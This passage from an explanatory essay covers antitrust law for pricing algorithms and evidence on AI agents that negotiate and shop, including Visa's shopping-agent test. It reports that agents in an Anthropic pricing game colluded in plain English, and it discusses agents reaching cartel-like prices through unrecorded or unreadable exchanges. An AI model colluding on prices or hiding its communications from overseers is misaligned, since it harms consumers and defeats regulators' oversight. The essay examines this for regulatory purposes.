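One view is that existing law already covers the dangerous cases. Mondaq's *What Happens In Vegas Stays In Vegas* proposes a "Bob test", under which software's conduct is probably anticompetitive if the same conduct would be anticompetitive for a person named Bob. Bob could not lawfully collect confidential prices from every hotel in town and tell each one what to charge. The RealPage settlements and *Cornish-Adebiyi* support this view, since both cases relied on the Sherman Act of 1890. McQuade (2025) disagrees, arguing that current antitrust law does not adequately address schemes like RealPage's.

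The Bob test is less useful when competitors have no common intermediary. If two bicycle shops buy separate programs that each learn to keep the price at $90, nobody has collected private data or agreed to anything. Clark and Ershov write that adopting pricing software independently would not violate competition law in most countries, even if the result is tacit collusion. They suggest that authorities could examine the software's pricing rules instead of looking for communication between companies. For example, an authority could test a program in simulated markets and flag it if it punishes price cuts. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that if algorithms turn out to promote collusion, the law could require companies to prove that their software did not contribute to a violation, or extend liability to the software's suppliers.

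Language-model agents would be harder to test in this way, because small changes in a prompt can change how they set prices. An article in PYMNTS warns that agents bargaining over something like the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like outcomes through exchanges that nobody records and people may not be able to read. The German study was possible only because petrol stations had to report their prices. If each passenger's agent negotiates a different fare in private, regulators may have no comparable data to examine.

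Oruc also doubts that companies know how to monitor agents that communicate with other companies' agents. But private negotiation between agents can leave as much evidence as a phone call. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded in plain English, and a stored copy of their messages would be strong evidence of an agreement. Regulators' ability to prove collusion may therefore depend on whether companies have to keep such records. Records would help much less against agents that reach high prices without exchanging messages.

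### Agents that negotiate and shop

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the public evidence on how well these agents perform is weak. For example, Liang and Xu's account of the Pactum agents Walmart uses relies on the vendors' web pages. Even reliable discount figures would not show how skilled an agent is. Walmart is such a large customer that a small supplier might offer the same discount in reply to a standard letter. To separate the agent's skill from Walmart's bargaining position, Walmart would have to randomly assign similar suppliers to the agent, a human buyer or the letter, and compare the final terms.

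None of this evidence shows how AI agents for unrelated companies bargain with each other in the field. In the accounts of procurement software, only the buyer has an agent, and the petrol and rental systems set or recommend prices without negotiating. Anthropic's Project Deal had agents on both sides, but they all represented colleagues in one office.

There is more evidence on whether language-model agents can choose the right product. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports a November test in which Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips. Another AI agent played the customer, who had a list of requirements but volunteered only some of them. For example, a television might have to work with a child's game console and come with a 30-day return period. The shopping agent had to ask about the missing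 requirements and then buy a suitable product.

The agents succeeded about 57 percent of the time. The best two, which ran on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, succeeded 82 percent of the time, followed by a Claude agent with 76 percent. Each agent made only 15 trips, so that gap amounts to about one purchase, and the order at the top could easily be due to chance. The five agents that cost the most to run averaged 67 percent, and the five cheapest averaged 50 percent. Visa, which ran the test, has an interest in the results because it is developing payment tools for AI shopping, though the results don't flatter the technology.

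The test involved no haggling, but finding out what the principal wants matters in a negotiation too. An agent that negotiates 10 percent off a television has done little good if the television doesn't work with its principal's game console. Roberts adds that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes an unauthorized purchase.
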